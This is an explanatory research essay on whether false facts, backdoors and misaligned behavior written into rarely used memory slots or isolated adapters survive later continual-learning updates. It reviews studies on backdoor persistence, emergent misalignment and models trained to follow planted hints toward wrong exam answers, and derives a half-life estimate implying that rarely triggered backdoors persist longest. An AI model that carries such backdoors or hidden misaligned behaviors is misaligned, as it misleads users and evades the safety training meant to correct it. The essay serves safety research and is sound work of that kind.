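# Persistence of harmful updates in rarely used memory slots and isolated adapters

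## Memory slots, adapters and the worry about harmful updates

A large language model does nearly all of its learning during training, after which its developer usually freezes the weights, tests the model and releases it. Continual learning is the study of how models can keep learning after that point. Several of its methods store new material in a small set of parameters and leave the rest unchanged, so that the model keeps what it learned earlier. These methods store a false claim or a planted behavior in the same kind of place as a useful fact, and it may be just as hard to overwrite with later training.

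Suppose an assistant that learns one fact at a time after release trains on a forum post that gives the wrong maximum dose for a common drug. A thousand ordinary updates follow, on subjects such as football results, changes to a software library and a company's holiday calendar. None of them mentions the drug, and nobody knows there is anything to correct. If every update adjusts the same weights, there is a fair chance that the later ones will have damaged the false fact, along with much else the model had learned. If each fact is instead stored in a separate part of the model, the wrong dose may still be there, intact.

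### Catastrophic forgetting and two ways around it

Researchers call that general damage catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trains on new material and loses abilities it had before. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) explain that this happens because developers optimize the same parameters throughout a model's life, so new training changes weights that older abilities depend on.

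Their main experiment is much like the drug example. They taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Each training batch contained only paraphrases of a single fact. They then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a separate question-answering benchmark. When they trained all the weights, the score fell by 89 percent.

One way to confine the learning is to use a memory layer, which looks up a few learned vectors in a large table and adds their weighted sum to the computation. Each entry in the table is a memory slot. Lin and colleagues trained only the slots that the model read heavily on the current batch but rarely on general text, which they call sparse memory finetuning. With this method, the score fell by 11 percent for the same amount of new learning. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) extends the approach to already pretrained language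 models and also reports fast learning with little forgetting.

Adapters are the other way to isolate updates. An adapter is a small set of added weights, usually in the low-rank form known as LoRA, that trains while the base model stays frozen. In the trivia experiment, the score with LoRA still fell by 71 percent, probably because one adapter learned all thousand facts and changed the model's output on every question, old or new. Adapters isolate updates from each other only when each task gets its own adapter and the old ones are not trained further. Later gradients don't reach a harmful update in an adapter that nobody trains again. If the adapter keeps training, they can change the update much as they would in ordinary shared weights.

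### How a memory layer looks things up

A standard transformer block has an attention step followed by a feedforward network. A memory layer replaces the feedforward network in some blocks with a table of N slots. Slot i has a key Kᵢ, which determines when the layer reads the slot, and a value Vᵢ, which the slot contributes to the layer's output. Let x be the model's internal vector for the current token. Lin and colleagues use the following lookup.

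1. A learned projection turns x into a query vector q(x) of the same length as the keys.
2. The layer finds the k slots whose keys have the largest dot product Kᵢ·q(x) with the query. Call this set I. (Splitting each key into two halves lets the layer find them without scoring every slot.)
3. A softmax over those k slots gives each a weight: sᵢ = exp(Kᵢ·q(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Kⱼ·q(x)), with j running over I.
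4. The layer adds up the values in proportion: y = Σᵢ sᵢVᵢ, again over I.
5. A gate lets the current input damp or amplify the result: output = (y ⊙ silu(xᵀW₁))ᵀW₂. Here W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and silu(z) = z·sigmoid(z).

In the trivia experiment, the table had a million slots. Each token used four parallel lookups with k = 32, so it read at most 128 slots. The other slots added nothing to the output, so training on that token gave their values no gradient. But every input passes through the query projection, the gate and the remaining layers. If later training changes these shared parts, a slot's effect can change even though its values don't. Sparse memory finetuning freezes these shared parts.

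### Slots and notes

Most features called "memory" in commercial assistants store text outside the model, which the model rereads each time. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (Knoche, 2026) lists the common ones: systems that retrieve documents on demand, user profiles that summarize past chats, and instruction files that a coding agent loads at the start of each session. Knoche wrote in early 2026 that no frontier model could learn by updating its weights during use.

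A memory slot is a pair of trained vectors inside the model, so nobody can find the wrong dose by reading it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from a retrieval system, but removing a harmful pattern from the weights requires surgically modifying the parameters, and there is no reliable way to do that. Memory slots complicate this contrast a little because they are weights stored at a known address.

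### Terms and measures

A *harmful write* is a parameter update that stores a false fact, a backdoor or a misaligned behavior, whether someone planted it or it arose by accident. *Later training* is any training that follows the harmful write and isn't designed to remove it. *Interference* is the change that training on one thing causes in what the model learned about another. *Isolation* is low interference that results from two updates using different parameters.

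A *backdoor* is behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the two standard measures. Write π for the model, x for an ordinary input, x ⊕ δ for the same input with the trigger added, and a* for the harmful behavior. Then

- attack success rate = E[1{π(x ⊕ δ) = a*}], the share of triggered inputs on which the harmful behavior appears;
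- false trigger rate = E[1{π(x) = a*}], the share of clean inputs on which it appears anyway.

The false activation rate matters because a model that always misbehaves also has an attack success rate of 100 percent. *BadEngram* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports 96.6 percent attack success and 0.1 percent false activation for a backdoor in a memory table.

*Lifespan* measures how long a backdoor lasts. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) studied federated learning, in which many devices jointly train one model and an attacker may control a few of them. It measures lifespan from when the attacker leaves until accuracy on the poisoned test set falls below a threshold, by default 50 percent. *SDBA* (2024) starts the count when the poisoning begins. If an attacker poisons for 40 rounds and accuracy stays above the threshold for another 60, the lifespan is 60 rounds by *Neurotoxin*'s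 definition and 100 by *SDBA*'s.

The wording of the 2022 definition picks the first epoch below the threshold, but its formula picks the last epoch above it. These epochs are adjacent if attack success only falls, but Zhan and colleagues found that it fluctuates during training, so they can be far apart. Lifespan also doesn't measure the attack success that remains below the threshold. Under the 50 percent rule, a backdoor that still fires on one in five triggered inputs counts as expired, though few operators would be happy to run a model that contains it.

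### Erased, masked or still there

The thousand updates may have *erased* the wrong dose, so that the parameters no longer hold it. The wrong dose may instead have *survived*, in which case the model still gives it when asked. Or the updates may have *masked* it, so that other parameters now suppress the wrong answer while the original write remains in place.

Behavioral tests cannot easily distinguish masking from erasure, and both occur. According to the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, recent work suggests that interference is less catastrophic than it looks, because models often retain knowledge of earlier tasks even when their performance on them has collapsed. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) describes a case in which safe behavior was masked. Reasoning training had made several models less safe. Removing the neurons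 tied to reasoning restored safe behavior, while removing random neurons had no effect.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, observed something similar with a harmful behavior. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They trained such a model, a version of GPT-4o, on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, after which it looked almost perfectly well behaved on the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data, the model gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41 percent of the time. The chat training had therefore either erased most of the behavior or hidden it in a way that this prompt did not reveal.

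*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a stricter test: if a capability is truly gone, restoring it should take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. The test also applies to harmful behavior, and He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report results in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* that allow a rough version of it. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples to follow planted hints toward wrong exam answers, which raised its rate of doing so from 26 to 70 percent. Corrective finetuning lowered the rate to 6 percent, and another 2,000 examples of the bad behavior then raised it only to about 36 percent. Restoring the behavior was no easier than creating it, which suggests fairly deep removal, though the two runs may not have used the same training settings.

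### The last-mover advantage, and what isolation adds

Safety training now comes near the end of development, so it can try to correct whatever bad material earlier stages left behind before the weights are frozen. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post of June 2026, calls this the "last-mover advantage" of safety interventions and argues that continual learning eliminates it. Tests before release would be less informative about the model that people use months later. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data would protect less, because the model could learn it afterwards, perhaps from a malicious user who supplies it one item at a time. Some schemes for supervising untrusted models might also become less effective.

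The post describes the risks of continual learning as much more severe where updates are unbounded, meaning that the model can drift arbitrarily far from the version that passed the tests, and where nobody can read what it has learned. It says AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release such systems to the general public, but it predicts open-source versions. As a partial remedy, it suggests a small dose of character training (training that reinforces the assistant's values) before each daily redeployment. It also lists a benefit of continual learning, which is that developers could correct a failure soon after it appears in use.

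Others had made parts of this argument earlier. Chan (2025), in a keynote at the CoLLAS conference on lifelong learning, warned that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a static model. Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, worries that misalignment could arise well into deployment, after audits, and spread through long-term memory or periodic retraining. Mallen calls this risk speculative and knows of no clear concrete example.

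The last-mover argument is that no scheduled correction follows a harmful write made after safety training. Ordinary updates can still weaken the write by accident, as they weaken everything the model learned earlier. When Zhan and colleagues put backdoors into three coding models and then gave them 3,000 harmless updates, attack success fell from 100 percent to 8, 20 and 7 percent. Zhang and colleagues explain such losses with a toy case in which the backdoor is stored in a single weight, and each round of training makes it more likely that a harmless update has overwritten that weight.

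Isolating parameters is meant to keep later training from overwriting what they store. The hypothesis is that a harmful write in parameters that later training rarely touches will therefore last longer than the same write in shared weights, just as a useful fact would. If so, daily character training would do little to correct a wrong drug dose when none of its prompts access the memory slot that holds it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes separating stable components, which carry the safety behavior, from plastic ones that learn. This separation would protect the safety training from new learning, but it might also keep safety training from correcting a harmful write in the plastic components.

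One difficulty with the hypothesis is that a slot does harm only when the model reads it, and reading it also exposes it to gradients during training. To persist and still do harm, a write must be active when it matters and idle during nearly all of later training. A backdoor meets this condition almost by design if its trigger is absent from ordinary data. The wrong dose meets it if the drug rarely comes up. A general disposition to deceive or give callous advice is much less likely to meet it, because it would show on prompts of every kind.

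### Why most of the evidence concerns backdoors

Most of the experiments test backdoors because they are easy to measure. The researcher knows when the write happened and which input should trigger the target behavior, and can often check for that behavior automatically. Measuring broad misalignment requires open-ended questions and a judge, usually another language model, and the misaligned behavior also appears less often. In experiments by He and colleagues, finetuning on insecure code produced misaligned answers 29.5 percent of the time.

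Those experiments also suggest that the results may not carry over. After corrective finetuning, He and colleagues trained their models on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. In the 20-billion-parameter model, the narrow habit of following planted hints partly returned, rising from 5.9 to 11.1 percent, while broad misalignment barely changed. The partial return is limited evidence, because the original model already followed such hints 26 percent of the time before being trained to do so, and the rate hardly moved in a smaller model (3.9 to 4.5 percent). Still, there is some reason to think a broad disposition works differently inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces broad misalignment to a set of internal features, which became less active after further finetuning on correct data. If a few widely used features produce the disposition, ordinary training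 has many more chances to change it than to change a memory slot used only when a trigger appears.

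## How sparse finetuning chooses which memory slots to write

Sparse memory finetuning chooses slots that the model rarely reads when processing general text. This protects the model's older knowledge, but it also tends to put new material, including harmful material such as a wrong drug dose, in slots that later training will rarely touch. This can happen without anyone intending it.

The method needs a rule for choosing slots because reading few slots per token isn't enough to prevent forgetting. Lin and colleagues trained every slot that the model read for a batch, and the model still lost older abilities. When the model processes a batch about the drug, it also reads slots that help with grammar or medical writing in general, and training on the batch changes those slots too.

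### Counting reads and scoring slots

The score is TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which comes from document search. A word is a good clue to a document's subject if it appears often in that document and seldom in others. In the memory layer, slots correspond to words and batches to documents.

1. Before finetuning, the developer runs the model on 1,000 random batches of DCLM, a large collection of web text. For each slot i, the developer records n(i), the number of those batches in which the layer read the slot at least once.
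2. For each new training batch, the training code counts c(i), the number of times the layer reads slot i.
3. The code gives each slot the score

   score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] · ln[(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)],

   where j runs over all slots and |B| is the number of background batches, here 1,000.
4. The code trains the values of the t slots with the highest scores and blocks the gradient to all the others. The keys and the rest of the model stay frozen.

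The fraction is the slot's share of the reads in this batch. The logarithm is large for slots that the background batches seldom read. It is ln(1001) = 6.91 for a slot that none of them read and ln(1001/901) = 0.105 for a slot that 900 of them read. If both slots have equal reads in the current batch, the second scores about 1/66 as much as the first.

The table shows how slots might rank for a batch of paraphrases of the forum post about the drug. The numbers are hypothetical, and real slots have no labels. The last column leaves out the division by total reads because that total is the same for every slot.

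| What the slot helps with | Reads in this batch | Background batches that read it | Log factor | Reads × log factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers and units | 2,000 | 900 | 0.105 | 210 |
| Names of medicines | 200 | 10 | 4.51 | 902 |
| This particular drug | 200 | 0 | 6.91 | 1,382 |

The slot for the drug ranks first, even though the batch reads it only a tenth as often as the punctuation slot. The punctuation slot scores zero no matter how often the batch reads it, because every background batch also read it.

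All the slots that the batch reads still contribute to the model's prediction, but the gradient updates only t of them. To do this, the code replaces the table of values M with m⊙M + sg(M) − sg(m⊙M), where m is a mask with 1 for chosen slots and 0 for the rest, and sg returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient. The three terms add up to M, so the output is unchanged, but the gradient reaches only the chosen rows.

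New writes therefore go to slots that general text rarely reads, and a large table has many of them. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), which introduced the lookup with split keys, reports that its models used all the slots in a table of 16,000 but only 80.3 percent of those in a table of a million. Lin and colleagues trained a different model, so the share used in theirs may differ.

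The background count is also fairly crude, because one read in a background batch counts the same as ten thousand. A slot that holds something important about a subject the web text hardly mentions will look almost unused, and its score will make it a candidate for training. Lin and colleagues suggest that future versions could give more weight to any nonzero count.

### How many slots a fact takes

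In the trivia experiment, each batch held 64 sequences of 64 tokens. At 128 reads per token, that is up to 524,288 reads, many of them from the same slots. Lin and colleagues set t to 500, which is 0.05 percent of the million slots, and found this was enough for the best performance.

Training on a statement helps the model answer a question only if the model reads some of the changed slots when it answers. The model reads different slots for different paraphrases of a fact, so Lin and colleagues looked for the slots that the paraphrases share. They define a fact's *core set* as the slots that the layer reads on every training paraphrase and again when the model answers the question. Core sets typically contained 100 to 500 slots.

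The model often needed to train far fewer than that. The paper gives three worked cases:

- how long a swimmer's ban for manipulating a drugs test lasted: 477 slots in the core set, 25 trained slots needed for a correct answer;
- the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*: 169 in the core set, 25 needed;
- the first US-born winner of golf's British Open: 193 in the core set, 100 needed.

The scoring rule doesn't use the question, so it could in principle pick slots that are specific to the paraphrases and useless for answering it. But in a sample of questions that Lin and colleagues inspected by eye, the tokens that accessed the chosen slots mostly matched those that accessed the core set, and were often at the edges of names.

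The smallest t at which the model got the answer right was 25, but this doesn't mean that a false fact is stored in only 25 slots. In ordinary use with t = 500, the same fact may be spread over several hundred slots, and a later batch that changed a handful of them might leave the answer intact. Lin and colleagues counted the slots that training had to change to teach a fact, but didn't test how many later training would have to damage to remove it.

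### What the rule did for forgetting

The main model's memory layer was in layer 12 of 22 and held value vectors of length 1,024. Lin and colleagues pretrained the model with this layer from the start, using the same data as for the ordinary comparison model.

The drops on NaturalQuestions given earlier (89 percent with full finetuning, 11 percent with sparse memory finetuning) are relative to low starting scores. The score is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary model stayed at 0.14 in comparison runs whose learning rates were apparently too low to teach it anything, so full finetuning reduced a poor score to almost nothing. The memory model started somewhat higher because it had retained more from pretraining. The difference between the methods is large enough that neither the low starting scores nor the memory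 model's higher start changes the ranking.

In a second experiment with longer material, Lin and colleagues split the Wikipedia pages behind 100 questions from the SimpleQA benchmark into 1,824 passages and trained on one passage at a time, using many synthetic rewordings of it. They raised t to 10,000 because a passage contains more than one fact. The model could learn the material about equally well with all three methods, and sparse memory finetuning again caused much less forgetting.

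Training only the top t slots taught the model about as much as training every slot it read, with less forgetting. Ranking slots by raw reads alone, without the background counts, gave similar learning at t = 500 but more forgetting. At t = 50, the model learned less and forgot more under this ranking. Sparsity therefore helps by itself, and the background counts help further, especially when few slots are trained.

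The last comparison changed the background corpus. Counts from NaturalQuestions worked about as well as counts from web text. Counts from the trivia questions themselves led to slightly poorer learning and much more forgetting. The method protects the slots that the model reads when processing the background corpus, so with these counts the score no longer steered training away from slots that matter for everything else.

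### Replications on Qwen

Two 2026 papers by the same four authors tested the method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model trained without memory layers. This is a harder test in one respect, since the memory has to be added to a model that is already trained. It is also closer to what most developers would do.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* removed the feedforward networks from three layers, put memory layers in their place, and trained these on a set of assistant conversations called OpenAssistant until the model worked again. It also proposed a different score, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Let p(i) be slot i's share of the reads in the current batch and q(i) its share in the background. Leaving out a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, the score is

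score(i) = p(i) · ln[p(i) / q(i)].

Both rules favor slots that the batch uses more than the background does, but the KL rule concentrates training more on the slots that the batch reads most. When a slot's share of the batch's reads doubles, its TF-IDF score doubles. Its KL score more than doubles, because the batch share p(i) also appears inside the logarithm. For a slot with a background share of 0.0001, raising the batch share from 0.001 to 0.002 multiplies the KL score by 2.6.

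TF-IDF preserved NaturalQuestions performance better when the model was trained on trivia facts, but the KL rule was more stable when it was trained on SimpleQA. The paper gives these results only as curves. It attributes the trivia result to a "constraint" that keeps the model close to the background distribution. That explanation is probably wrong, because the formula contains no such constraint and rewards slots whose use departs from the background.

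In a follow-up, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model for three passes on 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a four-choice medical exam. They put 16,384 slots in each of three layers, with four lookups of 16 reads per token, and trained the top 512 slots per layer at each step. Their background counts came from 2,000 single conversations. In the "replacement" versions, the memory replaced the feedforward network, as in the earlier paper. In the "additive" versions, the network stayed and the memory's output was a small addition to it, with a fixed or trained scaling factor.

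The measures of forgetting were accuracy on TriviaQA and perplexity on WikiText. Perplexity is lower when the model predicts ordinary text better.

| Method | MedMCQA accuracy (%) | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4 | 13.15 | 25.6 |
| Replacement, KL | 35.4 | 16.58 | 17.9 |
| Replacement, TF-IDF | 35.5 | 16.50 | 20.7 |
| Additive, KL | 36.9 | 12.72 | 25.2 |
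| Additive, TF-IDF | 34.6 | 12.77 | 25.5 |
| Additive with trained scale, KL | 37.8 | 13.14 | 22.3 |
| Additive with trained scale, TF-IDF | 36.9 | 13.46 | 24.5 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.47 | 19.3 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8 | 18.91 | 16.3 |

The additive KL version gained 2.5 points on the exam and lost almost nothing elsewhere. LoRA gained 4.6 points and full finetuning gained 5.4, but both lost much more elsewhere. The replacement versions did badly on every measure, which suggests that careful slot selection can't undo the damage from discarding parts of a finished model.

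This supports the original finding, though less strongly than a reader might infer from the table. The additive TF-IDF version forgot nothing measurable, but it also learned almost nothing (34.4 to 34.6 percent). These runs may have forgotten little partly because they learned little, and a LoRA run that stopped after gaining 2.5 points might also have forgotten less. Gupta and colleagues call the study a work in progress. They tested one small model on one subject, and they didn't separate the effect of sparse updates from that of the preparatory training on conversations.

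When the scale was trainable, selecting slots by KL led to more learning than selecting them by TF-IDF, but lowered the TriviaQA score by another 2.2 points. They think the KL rule may keep selecting the same heavily read slots, so that repeated updates damage any factual knowledge those slots hold. If so, a false fact in one of those slots would be exposed to the same damage and might not last as long. They didn't record which slots each rule selected.

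### Why the score doesn't protect a new write

Lin and colleagues compute the background counts once and never change them. This suits their purpose, which is to protect what the model knew before finetuning, but it means the score does not reflect anything the model has learned since.

Suppose training has just stored the wrong dose in a slot that none of the 1,000 background batches read. The write leaves the slot's log factor unchanged at 6.91. If a later batch reads the slot heavily, perhaps because it concerns a related drug, the slot will rank near the top again and training may overwrite the dose. The ranking doesn't distinguish a newly written slot from an empty one, so a correct dose could be overwritten in the same way.

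The later batch changes the slot's value only if it reads the slot enough to put it in the top t. A batch of football results probably won't read it that much. If a batch reads the slot only a few times, the value usually stays the same because hundreds of other slots score higher.

How often two batches update the same slot depends on the number of updates relative to the size of the table, which varies widely between the experiments. If each trivia fact took one training step, 1,000 facts with 500 slots each would make 500,000 updates in a table of a million slots, or one for every two slots. The 1,824 passages with 10,000 slots each make about 18 updates per slot. In the Qwen runs, 11,250 steps with 512 slots each make about 350 updates per slot in a layer. These are averages, and the scoring rule spreads the updates unevenly. Even so, the Qwen runs can't have kept each exam question in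 its own slots. They isolated the exam material from older knowledge to some extent, but not the batches of exam questions from one another.

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) found that tasks stored one after another in a hashed n-gram table, a related design, interfered with each other where they shared rows.

The evidence on this point is thin for sparse memory finetuning itself. Lin and colleagues and the two Qwen papers measured how well old knowledge survived new learning, but none planted a false fact or a backdoor and checked whether it survived later updates. The closest test is the F1 score on the 1,000 trivia facts, which the model learned in sequence. That score exceeded 0.7 with sparse memory finetuning, so many of the facts must have survived at least some later updates. But full finetuning and LoRA also exceeded 0.7 with their usual optimizer, even though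 they sharply reduced the model's performance on NaturalQuestions. On this measure, facts in isolated slots had no obvious advantage over facts in shared weights. The score could hide an advantage, though, because it averages facts followed by 900 updates with facts followed by ten.

### What refreshed counts would change

An operator could update the background counts with recent traffic. None of these studies did so, but the effect can be roughly estimated from the formula. If the operator added 1,000 batches of recent user conversations to the original 1,000 batches of web text, a slot that no batch had read would have a log factor of ln(2001) = 7.60. If 300 of the recent batches read the slot that stores the wrong dose, its factor would be ln(2001/301) = 1.89. A later batch would then have to read that slot four times as often as an unread one to give it the same score, so frequent questions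 about the drug would make the wrong dose harder to overwrite.

The refresh would do very little for a rare subject. A slot that just one of the 2,000 batches read has a factor of ln(2001/2) = 6.91, which is 9 percent below the maximum. The counts measure how widely traffic reads a slot, so one write barely changes them. A backdoor whose trigger never appears in the traffic would gain no protection, but it would hardly need any, because ordinary batches wouldn't read its slots.

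Refreshed counts could also interfere with a correction. With the original counts, a batch that states the right dose reads many of the slots that hold the wrong one, and those slots still score highly, so training changes the harmful write directly. With refreshed counts, those slots might score too low to be selected, and the correction would go into other slots that the same questions read. The correction might then only mask the wrong dose, so that the model answers correctly while the harmful write remains in memory. This is an inference from the formula, and it depends on how many less-used slots the questions share with the corrective text.

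If an operator replaced the old counts with counts from recent traffic, instead of adding to them, the model would probably forget more of its older knowledge, because slots that matter for subjects few users had raised lately would look free to overwrite. Lin and colleagues saw more forgetting when they took their counts from the trivia questions alone.

Other methods protect new writes by tracking the writes themselves. *MEMOIR* (2025), a method for making many successive edits to a model, stores each edit in its own subset of columns in an added memory matrix, which reduces overwriting of earlier edits. After each task, *Expandable and Differentiable Dual Memories with Orthogonal Regularization for Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (2025) permanently freezes the slots whose parameters changed most and adds the same number of new slots for the next task. The frozen slots still contribute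 to the model's output but receive no more gradient. If one of them held the wrong dose, a later batch with the right dose couldn't correct that slot and would have to counteract it by changing other parameters.

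## When later training changes a stored write

When a later batch trains a slot again, the new gradient may weaken a harmful write, strengthen it, or leave it unchanged. A short calculation shows which to expect and roughly how long the write will last.

### The gradient inner-product rule

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L_h(θ) for the loss on the harmful behavior, which is low when the model is likely to produce it. In the drug example, L_h is the negative log-probability of the wrong dose when somebody asks about the drug. Let G_h be the gradient of L_h, and let G_b be the gradient of the loss on some later batch. One step of plain gradient descent on that batch, with learning rate η, moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηG_b. Expanding L_h around θ gives

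L_h(θ − ηG_b) = L_h(θ) − η G_h·G_b + terms of order η².

For a small step, the loss on the harmful behavior therefore changes by about −η G_h·G_b, and the sign of the inner product determines the direction:

- if the product is negative, the loss rises and the step erodes the harmful behavior;
- if it is zero, the step leaves the behavior unchanged to first order;
- if it is positive, the loss falls and the step reinforces the behavior, even though nothing in the batch is harmful.

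Zhan and colleagues apply this rule to backdoors, and in their experiments a larger product generally went with a more persistent backdoor. The rule holds for any two things a model learns. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) uses the sign of the product to define transfer and interference between pairs of training examples. Both are symmetric, so if learning A damages B, learning B damages A. Sharing fewer weights reduces the potential for both interference and transfer. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives a version of the rule for updates in any direction, which matters for optimizers that don't follow the raw gradient.

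The rule is only local. Zhan and colleagues caution that gradients change over many updates, so a product measured at the start doesn't predict the whole course of training. The rule is also of little use for a behavior the model has learned very well. Once the model is almost certain of the wrong dose, G_h is close to zero, and the rule predicts almost no change whatever the next batch contains.

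*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) analyzes that situation in a simpler model, which learns only the weights on fixed features and uses squared loss. If the model has fully learned task A, and training on task B then moves the weights by Δ, the loss on A rises by exactly ½ΔᵀΣΔ, where the matrix Σ measures how strongly A's inputs use each combination of weights. This increase grows with the square of the distance moved in a given direction, so the second of two equal steps in the same direction adds three times as much loss as the first. A well-learned wrong dose could therefore seem unaffected by later training for a while and then be lost fairly quickly.

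### Applying the rule to slots

The output of a memory layer, before the gate, is y = Σᵢ sᵢVᵢ. This is linear in the values, so the gradient for slot i is simply sᵢδ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Take one token from a harmful prompt, with read weights sᵢ and gradient δ_h, and one token from a later batch, with read weights rᵢ and gradient δ_b. If training updates only the values of the slots in a selected set T, then

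G_h·G_b = (Σᵢ sᵢrᵢ) · (δ_h·δ_b), with i running over T.

For longer texts, the product is a sum of such terms over all pairs of tokens. The first factor in each term is the overlap between the two sets of reads. Softmax weights are never negative, so the overlap can't be either, and it affects only the size of the change. The sign depends on whether training on the two tokens would push the layer's output in the same direction.

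A batch of football results probably uses none of the memory slots that store the wrong dose. A correction uses many of them and trains the model toward a different output, so it weakens the write. The effect of a truthful batch about another drug is harder to predict. If the forum post said eight tablets a day, and eight is the correct limit for the other drug, training on the batch may move some of the same slots toward the same words, which would reinforce the false claim.

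When the overlap is zero, the result is exact because the update changes no parameter that the harmful prompt uses. The update can't affect the harmful behavior at any step size, provided that the prompt still reads the same slots. Isolation is meant to produce this case. If the two texts share slots and the product is zero only because terms cancel, the terms of order η² remain. *Distal Interference* (2024) makes the related point that a neural network can learn at one input without changing its output at a distant one if the gradients at the two inputs are orthogonal and, ideally, mostly zeros.

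A later batch can change a write in a given slot only if the batch reads that slot, the training code selects it, and the gradient there affects the harmful behavior.

### A half-life for a harmful write

Each condition has a rate, and together they give an estimate of how long the write lasts. Let p be the share of later batches that read the slot, q the share of those reads after which the training code selects it, and d the fraction of the write's remaining strength that one such update removes. On average, one training step leaves a fraction 1 − pqd of the write. After n steps, the fraction is (1 − pqd)ⁿ, or about exp(−pqdn), and it reaches one half when

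n ≈ ln 2 / (pqd).

With q = 0.5 and d = 0.05, the half-life is about 277 steps if one batch in ten reads the slot (p = 0.1) and about 277,000 steps if one batch in 10,000 does (p = 0.0001).

This formula is an original estimate and not a published result. The values of q and d are made up for illustration. It assumes that

- later batches are independent of one another, and p and q stay constant;
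- each update removes the same fraction of the write on average (batches that reinforce the write count as negative erosion, and if they predominate, it grows);
- a slot that gets no gradient doesn't change;
- the harmful prompt keeps reading the same slots;
- the strength of the behavior is proportional to what remains of the write.

The dependence on p has some theoretical support. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (Everett and Paquette, 2026) analyzes parameters that receive a gradient only some of the time, such as the vector for a rare word. If a parameter is active with probability p, plain gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηp) to reduce its error by a constant factor. The paper studies learning, not forgetting, but overwriting a slot amounts to learning a new value for it.

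The published experiments didn't measure p and q for individual slots, but the average of their product across all slots equals the number of slots trained per step divided by the total number of slots. The table below uses this average to give the half-life for an average slot, again with d = 0.05. It counts one training step per trivia fact.

| Run | Slots trained per step | Slots in table | Half-life (steps) | Length of run (steps) |
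|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia facts (Lin and colleagues) | 500 | 1,000,000 | 27,700 | 1,000 |
| Wikipedia passages (Lin and colleagues) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,390 | 1,824 |
| Medical exam on Qwen (Gupta and colleagues) | 512 | 16,384 per layer | 444 | 11,250 |

The trivia run lasted a small fraction of a half-life, while the exam run lasted about 25 half-lives. A write to an average slot would have survived the trivia run nearly intact but disappeared long before the end of the exam run. Individual slots could differ greatly from these averages, but the comparison suggests that "sparse" alone is a poor guide to how long a harmful write will last.

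The half-life describes how quickly a write weakens, but the model's behavior may not change at the same rate. If a write starts at eight times the strength needed to produce the wrong answer, the model will keep giving that answer for three half-lives, or about 830 steps at p = 0.1. Attack success could stay near 100 percent for most of that time and then drop.

How a write fades also depends on how many slots hold it. A write shared by hundreds of slots, as a trivia fact may be, fades gradually and at close to the average rate. Chance matters more when a single slot holds the write. With p = 0.0001 and q = 0.5, there is a 61 percent chance that no update reaches that slot in 10,000 steps.

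### Does a rarely read write do more harm?

If training rarely reads a slot because its subject is rare, users rarely ask about that subject either, so a harmful write that lasts a thousand times longer is not necessarily a thousand times worse.

Suppose the operator serves N requests for every training step, and a share u of them would activate the harmful write. If each activation counts in proportion to the write's remaining strength, the total over the life of the write is

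Nu / (pqd).

If use and training read the slot equally often, u equals p and the two cancel. The total harm is then N/(qd), or 40N with the values above, for both the common slot and the rare one. The common write does this harm within a few thousand steps, while the rare one does it over a few million.

So if a false fact comes up as often in training as in use, isolation makes it last longer but doesn't increase the total harm it does. Isolation may even reduce that harm, because models are eventually retired. If the operator retires the model after 10,000 steps, the common write will have caused its full 40N activations and the rare one only about N.

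The total rises when a write is used more often than it comes up in later training. If patients ask about the drug ten times as often as the training data mentions it, the wrong dose does ten times as much harm as it would if the two rates matched. The gap can be far larger for a backdoor, because an attacker who knows the trigger can use it as often as they like. If the attacker sends one triggered request every ten steps, the formula gives a total of 40 activations at p = 0.1 and 40,000 at p = 0.0001. If the trigger never appears in later training and no other text reads its slots, p is zero and the total has no limit under the formula. Rarity therefore makes a backdoor more dangerous, but it doesn't do the same for an ordinary false fact.

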